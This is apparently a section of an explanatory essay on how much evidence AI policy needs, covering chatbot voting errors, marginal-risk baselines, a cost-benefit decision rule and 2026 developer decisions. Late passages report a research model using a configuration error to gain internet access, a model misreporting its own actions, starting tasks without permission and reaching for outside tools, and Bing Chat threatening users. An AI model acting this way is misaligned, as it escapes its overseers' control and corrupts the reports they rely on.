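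Chatbots could also do harm without persuading anyone, by giving wrong instructions. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports that in an October test of seven systems, 13.9 percent of answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate. The testers judged that 5.9 percent of answers contained errors that could mislead a voter, for instance about a registration deadline. Anthropic objected that the testers had reached Claude partly through a programming interface, where some safeguards may not have been active. The testers replied that they had compared it with the ordinary website and found similar results. The test provides evidence about what chatbots tell people, but the number of people who missed a deadline as a result remains unmeasured.

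### Harmful compared with what?

Marginal risk is the risk an AI system adds beyond that of existing technology, so any claim about it needs a baseline. If a campaign replaces a canvasser with an AI, the persuasion experiments imply an extra shift of 5.9 points. If the AI reaches a voter nobody would otherwise have contacted, the extra shift is the full effect of about 13 points. If it replaces an equally persuasive chatbot, the extra shift is zero. Hackenburg and colleagues make a similar point about accuracy. Some models made more accurate claims than the human persuaders and others made far less accurate ones, while much existing political advocacy is misleading. AI persuasion could therefore leave voters better or worse informed, depending on what it replaces.

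The baseline a study uses can reverse its conclusion about risk. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) cites a 2023 study by the research organisation RAND in which people planned a hypothetical biological attack. Plans made with a language model were no more viable than plans made with the internet alone, and the models' answers often matched information already online. Without the internet-only group, the same answers might have looked alarming. The study's result applies to the models of 2023, and later models need their own comparison.

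A baseline that moves with each release can also hide how much risk has accumulated. If each of ten successive models adds 1 percentage point to the probability of some disaster, a developer can truthfully report every time that its new model adds little to what is already available, even though the ten together have added 10 points. A regulator can avoid this by also comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in a particular year.

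### The dispute over standards of proof

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of advanced models, partly because it addressed harms that nobody had yet observed. The same year, 17 researchers wrote that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the risks should "meet a high evidentiary standard". People who share this view want evidence to be credible and actionable, meaning it helps identify which intervention would work. They worry that rules based on speculation may be expensive and useless.

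Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to neglect certain risks systematically, because the available evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, for example, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its causes. Researchers also study what is easy to measure, and new dangers have no track record. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded on the tenth. By the calculation used earlier for ten clean models, nine successful flights are compatible at the 95 percent level with a failure rate of up to 28 percent.

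They also cite the example of the tobacco industry, whose defenders called for more research to delay regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress that it should not act without "reasonably positive evidence". The parallel is a good reason to ask who benefits from a demand for more proof. It is a weaker argument for acting on little evidence, because researchers had already linked smoking to lung cancer and the industry was disputing those findings. For some AI risks, such as loss of control over a future system, there are far fewer findings to dispute.

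A third position widens what counts as evidence. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Newsom commissioned after his veto, count theory, simulation and historical comparison alongside observed harm. They point out that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great damage. But physicists could base that prediction on a precise, well-tested theory. Nobody has a comparable theory of how language models behave, and several results in this field have surprised the researchers who produced them. Theoretical arguments about AI should count as evidence, but most deserve less weight than a prediction from physics.

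The disagreement is a narrow one about when to adopt costly restrictions against harms that have not yet happened. Bommasani and colleagues accept that governments face an "evidence dilemma", in which early action may prove unnecessary and late action impossible. All sides support rules meant to produce evidence, such as disclosure of safety tests, access for independent researchers and reporting of incidents. Casper and colleagues list 15 goals of this kind and find that Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea, the UK and the US could all do more to meet them.

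### A rule for deciding

Part of that dispute is about costs rather than proof. Suppose a harm would cause a loss *L* with probability *p*, and a measure that costs *C* would remove a share *r* of the expected loss. The measure is worthwhile if *p* × *r* × *L* is greater than *C*, or

*p* > *C*/(*rL*)

If the loss is 100 and the measure removes 40 percent of it at a cost of 1.5, the threshold probability is 1.5/(0.4 × 100) = 3.75 percent. A measure ten times as expensive would need a probability above 37.5 percent. It is therefore reasonable to ask for stronger evidence before adopting a more costly policy, and to act on a small probability when the measure is cheap.

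The evidence only has to show which side of the threshold the probability is on. *Observational vs. Experimental Data When Making Automated Decisions Using Machine Learning* (Fernández-Loría and Provost, 2025) applies this reasoning to choices such as which customers should see an advertisement. It shows that confounded data can sometimes lead to decisions as good as or better than those from a costly experiment. This can happen when the bias pushes estimates further in the right direction, or when a much larger sample reduces errors due to chance. The results are for many repeated choices about individuals, whereas a legislature that decides once has less opportunity for its errors to average out.

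Knowing the direction of an estimate's bias can be enough to make a single decision. If incident reports that are known to miss cases suggest a probability of 6 percent, the true figure is higher still, and a regulator with a threshold of 3.75 percent should act. If the reports suggest 2 percent, the regulator can't conclude anything, because the missing cases might raise the figure above the threshold. An estimate of 2 percent from a source known to overestimate would justify doing nothing. A biased estimate is much less useful when the direction of the bias is unknown, as with the estimates of algorithmic progress that selection could have pushed either way.

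A capability finding does not supply every term in the formula. The persuasion experiments do not estimate *p*, and *r* is a separate causal claim about the policy. For example, a legislature might require campaigns to label messages from an AI. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which such labels did not make messages less persuasive. If the law's only aim were to reduce persuasion, *r* would be close to zero and no probability of harm could justify the cost, though voters may still have a right to know that a message came from an AI. In the experiment, limiting the length and speed of replies reduced the AI's effect by about 30 percent. But such a limit would also make chatbots less useful to people who want a full answer, and a campaign could evade it by using an open model.

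The calculation also depends on marginal risk, meaning how much risk the AI adds. Suppose the probability of some attack is 10 percent without AI and 12 percent with it. A restriction that removes 40 percent of the AI's contribution saves 0.4 × 100 × 0.02 = 0.8, which is less than its cost of 1.5. A defence that stops 40 percent of all such attacks, whether or not the attackers use AI, saves 0.4 × 100 × 0.12 = 4.8. If the defence also costs 1.5, it is worth buying even though the restriction is not.

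### What the rule leaves out

The rule treats a 1 percent chance of losing 100 as equivalent to a certain loss of 1. This makes sense for losses that a society can absorb and repair, but nobody can correct a mistake about an irreversible loss. A legislature could account for this by counting such a loss as larger, and if it used 1,000 instead of 100, the threshold would fall to 0.375 percent. But somebody has to choose the number, and almost any measure would pass if the number were large enough.

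The rule also adds up costs and benefits regardless of who bears them. Suppose a developer would pay the whole cost of a safeguard but bear only a tenth of the loss, and strangers would bear the rest. For the developer, the threshold is 1.5/(0.4 × 10) = 37.5 percent instead of 3.75 percent. An honest developer that counts only its own costs and losses would then reject many safeguards that are worthwhile for society, which is a reason for regulation even when everyone agrees on the evidence.

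Waiting for better data can be worth more than acting at once. Imagine that the probability of harm is either 1 percent or 8 percent, and that a regulator considers the lower figure somewhat more likely, at 60 to 40. The average is 3.8 percent, just above the threshold, so acting now has an expected net benefit of only 0.02. If a study could reveal the true figure before any harm occurred, the regulator would act only in the 8 percent case and gain

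0.4 × (0.4 × 100 × 0.08 − 1.5) = 0.68

The study is therefore worth up to 0.66, even though it prevents no harm by itself. This is the strongest argument for rules that generate evidence. But if half the risk falls before the study's results are available, the gain from waiting drops to 0.04, which makes waiting only slightly better than acting now. When capabilities change within months, a two-year study may be worth very little.

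Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton researchers whom Casper and colleagues quote, reject the whole calculation. They argue that estimating the probability of a catastrophe from highly advanced AI is not meaningful because there are no past cases to calibrate the estimate. Applying the rule doesn't require a precise estimate, but it does require some grounds for judging whether the probability is above or below a threshold. When experts' guesses range from almost zero to more than half, the rule is mainly useful for identifying measures whose burdens are small enough to justify them under nearly any of those guesses.

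### What prompted decisions in 2026

A company rather than a legislature made the most visible decisions of 2026, without waiting for proof of harm to the public. In August, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons: the Hugging Face incident, and preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in the company's safety framework. Such a framework commits a company in advance to particular precautions if a model reaches a stated level, so people can agree on the response even if they disagree about when, or whether, it will be needed.

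OpenAI also reversed the burden of proof that applies in most disputes about regulation, where a lack of evidence is a reason to carry on. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), its largest planned training run was to stay on hold until smaller tests had provided more evidence of alignment, meaning that the model would behave as its developers intended.

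OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The model's access refuted the claim that the barriers were secure, and that one event was enough for the company to take a short, reversible measure.

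OpenAI based its decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra on tests rather than an incident. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*, reports that the model failed tests of safety and alignment, including honesty. InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, adds that the model misreported its own actions more often than the previous version did, started tasks without permission, and tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe.

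These findings concern the model's propensities, and they are more direct evidence about harm than a capability finding is. They don't identify a cause, since two versions of a model can differ in many ways, and OpenAI plans further research into where the problems came from. A company can decide whether to release one product without knowing why it misbehaves, but a law banning a particular training method would need evidence that the method causes the misbehavior.

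OpenAI could act quickly because it had the test results and could undo its own decisions. A regulator usually sees only what a company discloses, and repealing a law takes longer than lifting a pause. The September pause was also a smaller sacrifice than a permanent restriction would be, so it is a poor guide to how much evidence the company would want before accepting one.

### What the law asks for

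Existing law often requires an organisation to look for evidence without saying how strong the evidence must be. In their article on evaluation law, Ho and colleagues describe the White House budget office's 2025 rules for federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI. Agencies must test a system in realistic conditions before deploying it, assess its expected benefits and risks in writing, and monitor it afterwards. Their contracts must not prevent such tests. Private buyers don't have this protection, and a leading law school almost signed a licence that forbade any "test or review" of the AI product it was buying.

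Reporting duties set a causal standard, which can be fairly low. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident once it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. A provider that waited until it had ruled out every other explanation would report too late. The low standard also fits the decision rule, because an unnecessary report does little harm.

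Courts that award damages usually require more evidence of causation than regulators do. In common-law countries, a claimant typically has to show that the harm would probably not have happened without the defendant's conduct. Statistics about groups may not answer that counterfactual question for a single case. Suppose that each year 2 percent of firms without AI agents suffer a serious data breach, compared with 3 percent of firms with them, and that the agents cause the whole difference. Two of every three breaches at firms with agents would then have happened anyway, so without further evidence no individual victim could show that an agent was probably responsible. A regulator could still use the same figures to justify a rule, because preventing one breach a year for every hundred firms may be worth far more than the rule costs.
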